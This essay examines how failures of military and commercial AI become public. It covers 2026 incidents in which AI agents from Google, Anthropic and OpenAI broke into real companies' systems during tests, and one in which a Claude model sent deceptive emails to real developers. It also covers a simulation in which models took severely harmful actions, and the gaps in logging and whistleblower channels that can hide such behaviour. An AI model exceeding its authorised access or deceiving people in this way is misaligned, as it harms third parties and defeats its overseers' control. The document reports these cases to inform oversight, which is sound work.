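Google took longer to disclose that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Google confirmed the incident on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story and about seven weeks after Irregular's notice. Google said that Gemini had stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that Google reported no damage and did not consider the behaviour misaligned. Google may be right, but Anthropic's first account had been similarly reassuring, and neither article mentions an outside review of Google's transcripts.

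| Break-in, 2026 | First to notice | First public report | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | Three to five days |
| Claude, three incidents from April onwards | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Claude, January | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, 9 September | Seven to eight months |
| Meta's model, date unclear | Apparently Irregular | The Information, early August | Unknown |
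| Gemini, May | Apparently Irregular | The Wall Street Journal, September | About four months |

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, also disclosed an incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Record reports that the model sent deceptive emails to real software developers. So state secrecy does not always prevent this kind of disclosure, at least when a civilian institute does the testing and the people affected are members of the public.

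Most of the company disclosures seem to stem from a single discovery, when Hugging Face noticed an intruder. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, and Irregular notified the other developers at about that time. Before then, the companies had held records of the earlier break-ins on their servers for months. Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security firm, told Fortune she was "taken aback" by how long the companies took to detect the behaviour and by their lack of real-time monitoring.

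### What a supplier can see on a classified network

The companies could investigate and disclose these incidents because they had the transcripts and didn't need anyone else's permission to read or publish them. Anthropic has no transcripts when the Pentagon runs Claude on a classified network.

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the same court in April 2026 that it could not see the model after deployment and had no "kill switch". According to a declaration filed in Anthropic's support and described by AIChief, a contractor manages the closed system on which Claude runs. Anthropic cannot extract any data or see what government users type, and it can change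 the model only if the Pentagon approves and installs the change.

Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it could do, because the government was accusing it of being able to interfere with military operations. But its account is consistent with how closed networks work. The account implies that the Pentagon owns any logs of Claude's military use, and that either the Pentagon or its contractor holds them. If Claude exceeded its instructions on such a network, Anthropic's staff could not find the incident by searching transcripts, the method they used in July.

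Anthropic would also lose the ability to study the behaviour. After the summer's incidents, it built a simulation of the situation Mythos 5 had faced, and to do so its engineers needed to know in detail what the model had seen and done. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the school at Minab, he said he did not know whether or how Claude had helped to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA. He nevertheless said that the military had obeyed the principle that humans make the final decision. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that these statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who does not know how the military used a model cannot know whether it followed that principle. Amodei may have been relying on the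 military's assurances, in which case his statement does not independently confirm them.

The Pentagon may not know either whether a particular strike used AI. In February 2024, American strikes on more than 85 targets killed a man named al-Rawi. A senior official said at the time that AI had helped with the targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But when Airwars asked about the strikes, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific ones had relied on machine learning. Either nobody kept the record that an investigator would need first, or the military has it and its answer was wrong, which outsiders cannot show.

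An outside evaluator could not visit a classified network as easily as METR visited OpenAI. Under Obama's executive order, people may see classified information only if an agency has judged them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need the information for authorised government work. To read Secret or Top Secret logs, an evaluator would need a clearance of at least that level, and some intelligence and specially protected programmes require further approval. Background checks can take months, whereas METR's investigators were inside OpenAI eight days after its announcement.

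The requirement that the work be for the government is harder to satisfy than the background check. An evaluator with a Top Secret clearance has no right to read Claude's logs unless the government wants the evaluation. The government would also decide how much of the findings to declassify. OpenAI had a similar power over METR's report, but customers, victims and rivals were asking it for answers, and Hugging Face had published its own evidence. A foreign army that found an American AI agent in its network would be unlikely to publish what it found.

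### The dispute over military terms

Suppliers' contracts with the Pentagon are usually as hard to see as the logs. Anthropic's became partly public because the two sides fell out.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports that the company argued it had not developed Claude for lethal weapons without human oversight. The government refused any restrictions, and talks broke down. Fortune reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, seemingly without the contractual limits Anthropic had asked for.

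On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon made two designations under two laws, so the company had to challenge them in two courts (appeal brief, Anthropic 2026).

On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic and set aside one of the two designations. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court called the record behind the government's actions "slim". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility, according to Krumins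 (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November.

The government said it refused Anthropic's conditions because it wanted Claude for "all lawful uses" and would not let a private company dictate how the military used its tools in an emergency, according to S&P Global. Its lawyer Sharon Swingle told the appeals court that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic and saw a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defended the government's view. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that the military cannot plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

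This argument is serious because a commander cannot wait during an operation for a company to decide whether its terms allow the next step, and because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But it supports refusing the contract more than it supports the blacklisting. Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar said that a government that distrusted Claude could simply stop buying it. Two lawyers quoted by Fortune saw a contradiction in calling a supplier an urgent threat while planning to keep using its product for six months.

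Government lawyers also told the California court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The lawyers meant this as a reason to distrust the supplier, but it is equally a reason to keep good logs, because testers who cannot predict a model's behavior by inspecting it have to watch what it does in use.

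The public learned from the dispute what limits Anthropic had asked for and how little the company could see of the military's use of Claude, but much less about how Claude had performed. If the Pentagon had known of a case in which Claude disobeyed its users in an operation, it would have had a strong motive to tell the judges, in a sealed filing if necessary. The thin record in California is therefore weak evidence that officials knew of none, though they might not have looked. Anthropic's conditions would have banned two uses of Claude but would not have given the company access to the logs of any others.

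## The rules of 2025 and 2026 on who may speak

AI companies can see little of how the military uses their models, so news of a failure usually has to come from the soldiers, civil servants and contractors who work with the models. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth changed the rules on complaints, contact with Congress and reporters' access to the Pentagon building. These changes affect most of the ways an insider could report a failed AI system, although they were not about AI.

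### Whom an insider may tell

Legal protection depends mainly on who receives the report. Under the Military Whistleblower Protection Act, nobody may stop service members from lawfully contacting a member of Congress or an inspector general, or punish them for doing so. The act also protects service members who tell superiors about lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

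Employees of defence contractors have similar protection under section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. They may take concerns to a member of Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the officials who oversee the contract, or the company managers who investigate misconduct. The statute applies to any company with a Pentagon contract or subcontract, including AI companies. It does not cover work for intelligence agencies, which falls under other laws, and it gives nobody a right to disclose classified information.

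A faulty AI may not fit the statute's categories. An engineer who finds that a targeting program often marks the wrong people can point to a specific danger. It would be harder to show a specific danger from an AI agent that entered a network without permission but did no damage, although its behavior may be the more important warning.

Classified information may go only to someone cleared to receive it. A 1998 law lets staff of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies report an urgent concern to the inspector general. If the inspector general finds the concern credible, it goes to the head of the agency and then to the intelligence committees of Congress.

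The law generally does not protect people who go to a reporter. Civil servants are a partial exception, because most of them may disclose serious wrongdoing to anyone if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release. This exception would not cover the error rate of a secret targeting system. The lists of protected recipients also do not include the company that built a model, so a soldier who sees Claude misbehave on a classified network has no clear right to tell Anthropic.

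### Complaints to inspectors general

On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's Robert Storch. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons.

Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she reasoned that he could give notice and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later. On this reading, the law protects an inspector general from dismissal by the president for only about a month. The case resumed in July 2026, and other remedies, such as back pay, were still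 undecided.

Storch's old office has continued to publish evaluations, but Hegseth changed how complaints are handled. In a memo of 30 September 2025, he ordered the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force to work with the office on new procedures. Investigators must assess each complaint's credibility within seven days, then either close it or open an investigation, according to Defense News' *What troops need to know about Hegseth’s new memos for the force*. Every two weeks they must update the complainant, the person complained about and that person's commander in writing. They must also dismiss complaints made more than a year after the event or without new evidence, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth orders IG overhaul sparks oversight alarm*. The memo also ends anonymous complaints, according to AP's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*.

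Hegseth argued that people had "weaponized" the complaint process. Some current and former officials agreed that complaints could be used to settle scores, because an open complaint can delay a promotion or retirement. One thought that fewer frivolous complaints would give investigators more time for important ones, according to a Reuters article carried by StratNews Global. Reuters reported in *'Assault on oversight': Hegseth overhaul of military watchdogs spurs concern* (2025) that the officials it spoke to did not know of any earlier deadline for evaluating complaints. An officer under false suspicion could therefore have waited a long time to be cleared.

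Critics replied that the changes would also deter honest complaints. In their *Letter to Pete Hegseth*, Democrats on the House oversight committee wrote that Hegseth had offered no evidence of weaponisation. He also had a personal interest in the changes, because the inspector general was then investigating his handling of classified material (ABC News, 2025).

Much of this argument concerned abuse and discrimination, but the new procedures could be even harder on people who make technical complaints. Perhaps five people have seen the results of a failed AI test. If one of them complains, the commander will learn about the complaint within weeks and can probably guess who made it, even if investigators never disclose the name.

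Seven days may be too short to decide whether a complaint about an AI's behaviour deserves an investigation, though it is enough for a complaint about a missing log, because an investigator can ask to see the log. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its models' break-ins and still took about six weeks to withdraw its first explanation. Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) reports that Hegseth also told the armed services to explore using AI, with human oversight, to meet the deadline. Software that compares new complaints with old ones might underrate an unfamiliar kind of failure.

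The one-year limit is a problem when faults stay hidden. The analyst recorded the change to the building at Minab in 2019, and the missile hit the school in 2026. A complaint after the strike about the unconnected databases would have concerned a fault at least six years old, though investigators could have treated the strike as new evidence.

### Conversations with Congress

A Department of War (2025) order of 15 October requires staff to get approval from the department's legislative affairs office before any official contact with Congress. Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, signed the order, which has no end date. It applies to top commanders as well as junior analysts, and it covers required reports, answers to lawmakers' questions and technical help with drafting bills.

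The order exempts the inspector general and leaves whistleblower rights intact, so an Army tester can still report a dangerous program to a senator. But if the senator's staff call to ask how the program did in its last trial, the tester needs approval before answering as an official. Many people who would answer that question would never file a complaint, because they don't think of a disappointing test as wrongdoing.

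Hegseth and Feinberg wrote that unauthorised contacts, "no matter how well-intentioned", could undermine the department's priorities in Congress. This is a reasonable concern for an organisation whose branches compete for money. A spokesman told Axios (*Hegseth*, 2025) that the department wanted more accurate and responsive communications, and that Congress would still get information from the same people. The claim about Congress is hard to reconcile with the order, which Breaking Defense described as a shift from previous policy. CNN (2025) noted that getting approval for every contact would be logistically challenging.

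The House investigators who examined the Patriot in 1992 interviewed officials in the office that managed the missile. Under the order, the legislative affairs office would have to approve such interviews first, so the Pentagon's leaders would know early what a committee was looking for. They would also know which offices had given members of Congress access to secret programmes, because the order required a list of them.

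GAO works for Congress, but the order does not mention GAO, and its auditors kept interviewing Pentagon officials about AI and weapons testing in 2026. A committee that expects delays can therefore ask GAO to investigate instead, though an audit can take two years.

### Press passes and escorts

In October 2025 the Pentagon asked reporters to sign a statement that they had read and understood new terms for their building passes. The terms allowed the Pentagon to treat a reporter who solicited non-public information as a security risk and take the pass away. A public call for tips could count as soliciting, so a reporter who asked on social media for accounts of failed AI tests could have lost a pass even if nobody replied.

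*US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists* (Singh, 2026) reports that one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign. Reporters from The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, CNN, Fox News and many others handed in their passes. The Pentagon issued passes to new outlets, many of which support the administration. One was Timcast Media, whose founder, Tim Pool, said it was "not an investigative news organization".

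The New York Times sued twice. The main steps are set out in the opinion in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026) and in Singh's article:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March | Judge Paul Friedman strikes down the main terms and orders the Pentagon to return seven Times journalists' passes |
| 23 March | The Pentagon closes the reporters' workspace and requires an escort for every visit |
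| 9 April | Friedman rules that the new policy violates his order |
| 27 April | An appeals court lets the Pentagon keep the escort rule during its appeal |
| 30 June | In the second lawsuit, Friedman blocks the escort rule as probable retaliation |
| 16 July | The appeals court again lets the Pentagon keep it for now |

In March, Friedman found that the terms gave journalists "no way" to know how to work without losing their passes, according to PBS's *Judge sides with New York Times in challenge to Pentagon policy*. The Pentagon replaced the ban on solicitation with one on "intentional inducement of unauthorized disclosure". Its lawyers said the revised policy protected all routine newsgathering, TheWrap reported. But Timothy Parlatore, an adviser to Hegseth, told the Times that the revision used "more words to say the same thing".

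The escort rule is still in force. Reporters may enter only for a scheduled briefing or interview, and an official must stay with them throughout. The appeals judges thought a rule applying to all journalists was probably not harsh enough to count as retaliation. They have not made a final decision, and the case was still open in mid-August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New York Times v. Department of Defense*.

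### Whether the rules have reduced leaks

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said in the lawsuit that before October 2025 journalists had regularly contacted the press office about sensitive or classified information they had obtained. After most of them left the building, he said, these contacts "dropped dramatically". He thought reporters with free access to the corridors could watch patterns of activity and work out whom to ask and when.

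Friedman was not persuaded. He pointed out that the number of calls to a press office does not measure how many secrets reporters have learned. A newspaper that no longer expects a useful answer may call less often. The Times gave evidence that it was obtaining as much non-public information as before, and the Pentagon offered no evidence to the contrary. Friedman also noted that contractors and cafeteria workers walk the same corridors without escorts.

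The reporting on failed military AI supports the Times. The Wall Street Journal and Reuters published accounts of Anduril's failed tests in late November 2025, more than a month after their reporters gave up their passes. The New York Times had no passes on 11 March 2026, when it reported the preliminary findings on Minab. The Anduril stories relied largely on leaked documents, which a source can pass on anywhere. However, those reporters had worked on the stories for months and may have met their sources before the rules changed.

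A Pentagon pass helps reporters check stories more than it helps them obtain secret documents. Julian Barnes, the Times reporter who joined the lawsuit, testified that he often had to speak to a dozen or more officials and other staff in a day. Now he needs an appointment and an escort for each conversation, and he rarely finds the trip worthwhile. Chris Meagher, a former Pentagon spokesman, testified that informal talks let officials correct reporters' misunderstandings early. Without those talks, mistakes like the 2023 story of the drone that killed its operator are more likely. The Pentagon answered that no reporter had been kept out for lack of an escort and that 60 reporters had attended media events, but an official event is a poor place to ask about a failed test that nobody has announced.

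Reporters can still see some military technology elsewhere, as they did at the Army's network test in July 2026, but the Army chose the exercise and the date.

Continued leaks do not prove that the rules have had no effect, because nobody can count the people who decided to keep quiet. Minab was also unusual because more than 150 people had died and officials in several agencies knew something about it, so a reporter needed only a few of them to talk. Only a handful of people may know about a failed laboratory test, and the public would not notice if all of them kept quiet.

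The effect on Congress is also hard to measure. Hegseth let two deadlines pass without releasing the Minab investigation, but the order on contacts with Congress can't explain that, because senators had written to Hegseth himself and he did not need approval from an office that works for him.

Other changes may matter more than the written rules. The cuts to DOT&E and to the civilian-harm staff left fewer people whose job is to find failures. According to Cohen's sources, the Pentagon and Central Command have also used special classification powers to keep even basic planning details about the Iran war from other parts of the military. Officers who do not see the details of a bad strike cannot leak them, report them to an inspector general or warn another unit.

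Officials also have the example of General Jeffrey Kruse, the Defense Intelligence Agency director who lost his job after CNN reported the agency's assessment of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The agency had assessed the strikes without being asked, because it assumed that this was its usual job. Cohen's account does not suggest that Kruse leaked the assessment. The head of an AI testing team could reasonably conclude that an unwelcome report puts its author at risk, whoever leaks it. Whistleblower law offers little help here, because it protects people who report wrongdoing, and Kruse's agency had only done its normal work.

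## What the cases have in common and how much the channels miss

Nobody can count the failures that insiders decided to keep quiet about, but we can compare the ones that became public. The table gives the lag in brackets after each date. A spokesperson's answer to a reporter does not count as an official document.

| Failure | First public report | First official public document | First channel | Still unknown |
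|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot misses the Scud at Dhahran, 25 February 1991 | 26 February 1991 (one day) | Army findings, June 1991 (three to four months) | News of the deaths | Little |
| Patriot shoots down a Tornado, 22 March 2003 | March 2003 (days) | 14 May 2004 (nearly 14 months) | News of the deaths | Details in a classified American review |
| Patriots shoot down an F/A-18, 2 April 2003 | April 2003 (days) | December 2004 (20 months) | News of the death | How operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile |
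| Air Force program misjudges missiles, date unknown | December 2021 | None | A general's remarks | The program, its maker and the date |
| Maven misidentifies objects, test dates unknown | February 2024 | None | Press article with Pentagon data | Which kind of error was more common |
| Lavender marks the wrong people, from October 2023 | 3 April 2024 (about six months) | Only a statement disputing the account | Six anonymous officers | The threshold, and how the army checked its sample |
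| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020, possibly not a failure | March 2021 (3 to 14 months) | The same UN report | UN experts | Whether any drone chose its own target |
| Lattice boats idle, May 2025 | 27 November 2025 (about six months) | None | Leaked Navy report | Whether anyone corrected the software |
| Drone boat capsizes a towboat, 23 June 2025 | 1 July 2025 (eight days) | None | Anonymous sources | Why the drone turned back |
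| Two drone boats collide, July 2025 | 20 August 2025 (three to seven weeks) | None | Leaked videos | Why the first boat stalled |
| Security flaws in NGC2, memo of 5 September 2025 | 1 October 2025 (26 days) | None | Leaked memo | Whether the network now logs its users |
| Two Altius drones crash, November 2025 | Late November 2025 (under four weeks) | None | Leaked test summary | The cause |
| Missile hits the school at Minab, 28 February 2026 | 28 February 2026 (same day) | No findings by early December (over nine months) | Social media | Whether Maven proposed the target |
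| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 (three to five days) | OpenAI's statement, 21 July (8 to 10 days) | The victim | An outsider's account of why the tests continued |

The table omits the Patriot's 1991 interception rate because it has no single date. It also omits the story of a drone killing its operator, because the killing never happened.

### Patterns and exceptions

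Eight of these failures involved American military systems and became public in 2021 or later. Six have a known date, and the median lag before they became public is between two and four weeks. The two without a date are the Air Force's missile-recognition program and Maven's misread images. In both cases the failure was a rate of wrong answers in tests rather than a single event, so there was no particular day on which an outsider could have noticed it.

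Auditors, inspectors general and DOT&E were not the first to report any of the eight cases. Five came out through leaked material or anonymous sources. Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), which revealed the July collision, drew on a dozen people familiar with the programme, and it is hard to keep a programme quiet when that many people are willing to talk about it.

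News of a failure usually spreads fastest when outsiders are at the scene, as they were at Minab and with the drone boats. NGC2 is an exception, because its flaws were public in 26 days even though nothing crashed and nobody outside the Army could have seen them. An official had already diagnosed the problem and described it bluntly in a memo. According to Stone, the memo included the sentence "we cannot see what users are doing", which a reporter could understand without technical training. Most software faults are probably never described so plainly in a memo.

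When a failure kills people, the news comes out quickly, but the official explanation takes longer. Officials explained all three Patriot failures, though each explanation took months and the slowest took 20. They have published no explanation for any of the eight recent American failures. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2025 failures all happened less than 20 months ago. But GAO has already had an opportunity to address the NGC2 memo, and its audit of the network, published 349 days after the memo, did not discuss it.

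These lags can't be assumed to be typical of military AI, because a table of known failures leaves out those that are still secret, and those have the longest lags. A failure from 2025 could show a lag of at most two years by the end of 2026, even if the usual lag were ten. The table also overrepresents cases that made good stories. GAO reports that the Pentagon has hundreds of uses of AI, but the eight failures involve fewer than ten systems. Either the other uses have had very few failures, or most of their failures have not become public.

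### What two lists can reveal about a third group

People who count fish or war deaths also work from incomplete records. If they have two lists compiled independently, they can use the overlap to estimate how many cases are on neither list.

In an example with invented numbers, officials list 12 failures in a year, reporters list 15, and 5 failures appear on both lists. The reporters therefore found 5 of the officials' 12, or about 42%. If their 15 are also 42% of all failures, the total is 12 × 15 / 5 = 36. The two lists together contain 12 + 15 − 5 = 22 different failures, so the other 14 are on neither list.

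With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of four would give a total of 45, and an overlap of six would give 30. A false entry also distorts the result. If one of the reporters' 15 were a false story, like the one about the drone that killed its operator, the corrected estimate would be 12 × 14 / 5, or about 34.

The bigger problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that a failure on one list is no more likely to be on the other. Suppose the officials find many of their cases by reading the newspaper. They still list 12 failures, but 10 of them are now also on the reporters' list, which makes the reporters look more thorough than they are. The formula gives 12 × 15 / 10 = 18. The two lists together contain 17 different failures, so only one seems to be missing, although the true total may still be 36.

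The OECD's tracker of AI incidents would be an extreme case because it takes its entries from press articles. If it copied all 15 failures the reporters had covered and added none, the formula would give 15 × 15 / 15 = 15, which could be misread as evidence that no failures were hidden.

Lists can also overlap too much without any copying, because some failures are easier to notice than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 20 crashes and 100 hidden software faults. Officials and reporters work separately, and each group finds half of the crashes but only 5% of the faults. Each list then has 15 entries, and on average about five of them, nearly all crashes, are on both. The estimated total is about 43, but the true total is 120. For military AI this is the more worrying error, because keeping officials and reporters more separate would not remove it.

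The estimate would instead be far too high if officials published only what reporters had missed, because the two lists would barely overlap. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, found that such low overlap is less common in practice. In records of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, most pairs of lists overlapped more than independent lists would.

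Lum and Ball then applied this experience to killings by American police. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had compared two government lists covering eight years, which together contained 5,324 deaths, 1,681 of them on both lists. The bureau assumed the lists were independent and estimated a total of 7,427 deaths, with 2,103 on neither list. But for one of the lists, 26 states had relied entirely on the media to find cases, so a killing that made the news was probably more likely to be on both. When Lum and Ball corrected for the kind of overlap they had seen in the five countries, the total rose to about 10,000, with roughly half of the deaths on neither list. The correction assumes that American lists overlap for similar reasons to those abroad, which is plausible but hard to check.

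With a third list, researchers can measure how strongly the other two depend on each other. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide by HRDAG, the human-rights statistics group that Lum and Ball worked with, warns that two dependent lists alone are unlikely to give the right total. For failures of military AI, the public has only one list, which consists of press reports, because the Pentagon does not publish another.

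### Who exposes corporate fraud

Economists have better data on corporate fraud, which also involves insiders who know more than the public and organisations that would rather keep quiet. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 articles per case to find out who had started each exposure. For the energy company Enron, for example, they named the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower.

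In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors, whose job was to check the accounts, exposed only about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, exposed 7%. When the researchers gave more weight to the costliest frauds, the media's share rose to 24%.

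The results resemble the table of military failures, in which employees and journalists also exposed more than the official examiners did. But short sellers and stock analysts together exposed more than a quarter of the fraud cases, and they have little information to use when a programme is classified. Companies also have to publish accounts that outsiders can search for contradictions, while nobody publishes quarterly error rates for a targeting programme.

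The study is more directly useful on what makes insiders speak. In health care, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers attribute the difference to a law that lets people who report false claims against the government keep 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Defence contractors also bill the government, so people who report them can earn the reward too, but only if there was a false claim. An engineer who reports that an honestly sold program has stopped following its instructions would probably get nothing. Of the whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result. The researchers found no evidence that the legal protection Congress introduced after Enron had any effect.

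### How much fraud stays hidden

A second study, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), estimated the share of frauds that nobody exposes, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as a natural experiment. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After Enron's fall, they all had to find new auditors, who were anxious not to miss another scandal. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for fraud.

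The researchers looked only at frauds that began before this scrutiny started. They assumed that fraud had been equally common at Andersen's clients and at other companies, which their tests on earlier data supported. They also assumed that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's clients. On those assumptions, the share of fraud that is normally exposed equals the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's clients. For example, if fraud were exposed at 3% of Andersen's clients and 1% of other companies (invented figures), the share would be one third.

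Their real estimate was also about one third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%, so about two frauds stayed hidden for each one that came out. The true share that came out may be even lower, since even eager auditors miss some frauds. But the companies settled these cases out of court, so some of the alleged frauds may not have been frauds.

Multiplying the known military failures by three would be wrong, because the one-third figure comes from listed companies. Those companies face yearly audits, lawsuits and investors with money at stake, and an experimental targeting program faces none of these. This is a reason to expect that a smaller share of military AI failures becomes public, but nobody has measured that share. The study's method of finding a moment when scrutiny suddenly increased and counting what turned up is more useful here than its estimate.

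When Anthropic began searching its records in July 2026, at least five break-ins by AI models, four by Claude and one by Gemini, had already happened without the public knowing. All five became public within about two months. The sample is tiny, and it leaves out OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which the victim disclosed and which prompted the search. Still, before the search, the companies had missed or kept quiet about all five break-ins, even though they had complete transcripts, a commercial interest in looking trustworthy and no secrecy laws to obey.

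### The official list of nuclear accidents

The Pentagon has a history of incomplete lists. For decades it has said there were 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons, all between 1950 and 1980. In 1980 a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw its warhead into a ditch. That accident led the Pentagon to draw up the list, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). The Defense Monitor's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* soon called the list incomplete and vague, and said the reporting system did not cover all significant mishaps.

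The journalist Eric Schlosser later used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a 225-page Pentagon document that describes about 1,000 accidents and incidents with nuclear weapons from July 1957 to March 1967. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), he acknowledges that many were trivial. The short list covers accidents that meet a strict definition, such as a fire, an explosion or a lost weapon, while the long one includes minor mishaps, so it would be misleading to say that the Pentagon had hidden 97% of its accidents. Schlosser also found a figure from a 1970 report, cited in Global Security Newswire's *Q&A* (2013), that at least 1,200 nuclear weapons had been in significant incidents or accidents since 1950. This figure could also mislead, because it counts weapons, and one accident can involve several.

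Individual omissions are better evidence than the totals. In January 1961, a fighter at the Lakenheath air base in England dropped its fuel tanks on the runway. The fuel caught fire, and flames surrounded the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft until firefighters put them out. The accident is not on the list of 32, and Schlosser says that both governments denied it. Yet by his count the list includes 16 accidents that could not have caused a nuclear explosion. Because of secrecy, two of the leading safety engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, who could have used the information in the longer document to make the bombs safer, had never seen it until he showed it to them.

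This comparison involves the same department and some of the same secrecy rules. It shows that an official count can be correct by its own definition and still leave out serious events, but it does not provide a ratio that can be applied to AI. Nuclear weapons were more secret than most AI is today, which may have widened the gap. But they were objects that somebody had to guard, count and sign for, and the armed forces had a system for reporting accidents with them. Schlosser could request the longer document because people had written the incidents down.

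### Why misbehaviour is harder to learn of

Of the 14 cases in the table, only OpenAI's agents clearly acted against their operators' intentions. Military AI may rarely do this, but it is unclear whether the public would have learned of the military cases in the same way if misbehaviour had caused them.

A test summary recorded that the Altius drones had crashed. If the software had instead completed the flight by a route its operators had forbidden, the aircraft would have landed intact, the test might have counted as a success, and a reporter's source would have had no crash to mention. Something similar happened with Claude. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations that Claude had broken into, neither had noticed the break-in.

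A machine that moves among people is an exception, because people can see what it does. The crew of the support boats saw the drone turn back towards them, and would have seen it whatever the cause. But they could not have told whether its program was following a bad rule or acting against its instructions. The investigation found a human mistake, and such a finding makes it easier to stop looking for other causes.

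The same temptation exists in the other cases. In 2003 the American command emphasised the Tornado's faulty identification equipment, while the British also examined how the Patriot's computer classified aircraft. At Minab, people had entered the wrong information years earlier, so there will always be a human error to blame, even if the software was also at fault. Schlosser found a similar habit in the nuclear force, where commanders severely punished the technician who used the wrong tool and spared the leadership. Blaming an operator is especially convenient when the alternative is suspecting a program that many other units use.

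Maven's accuracy figures could hide misbehaviour, because a tester who finds that a program was right 60% of the time has not learned why it was wrong the rest of the time. If the program made a few of those errors by ignoring an instruction, such as to leave uncertain objects unmarked, they would look like the others. The officers who used Lavender had even less chance of noticing misbehaviour, because their brief checks did not cover how the program had reached its rating.

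NGC2 is the clearest case in which proof would have been impossible. An AI application on the prototype could have opened files it should not have read, and there was no log that would have shown this.

Where logs exist, few people have both the clearance to read them and the technical knowledge to tell a strange decision from a reasonable one. The Pentagon's office for building trust in AI is short of staff. Even Anthropic, with full transcripts of its own models, misjudged them at first.

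A breakdown can become public because one sailor saw a boat sink and told a friend, but misbehaviour becomes public only if somebody keeps a log, somebody qualified reads it and recognises the behaviour, and somebody is willing to tell. If each step happened half the time, independently of the others, the public would learn of one case in eight. The figures are invented and the steps are not independent, but the chance that the public learns of a case falls quickly as the number of necessary steps grows.

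### The case that digital systems make it easier

A good argument on the other side is that AI agents can leave more complete records than older weapons did. American crews in the Gulf did not connect recorders to their Patriots, and Schlosser says that the routine nuclear mistakes of the Cold War "were rarely jotted down and recorded". A careless ground crew could arm a bomb by accident, disarm it and never mention it. A modern AI agent can record every command as it works, often with its written reasoning, and it does not leave out mistakes to protect friends.

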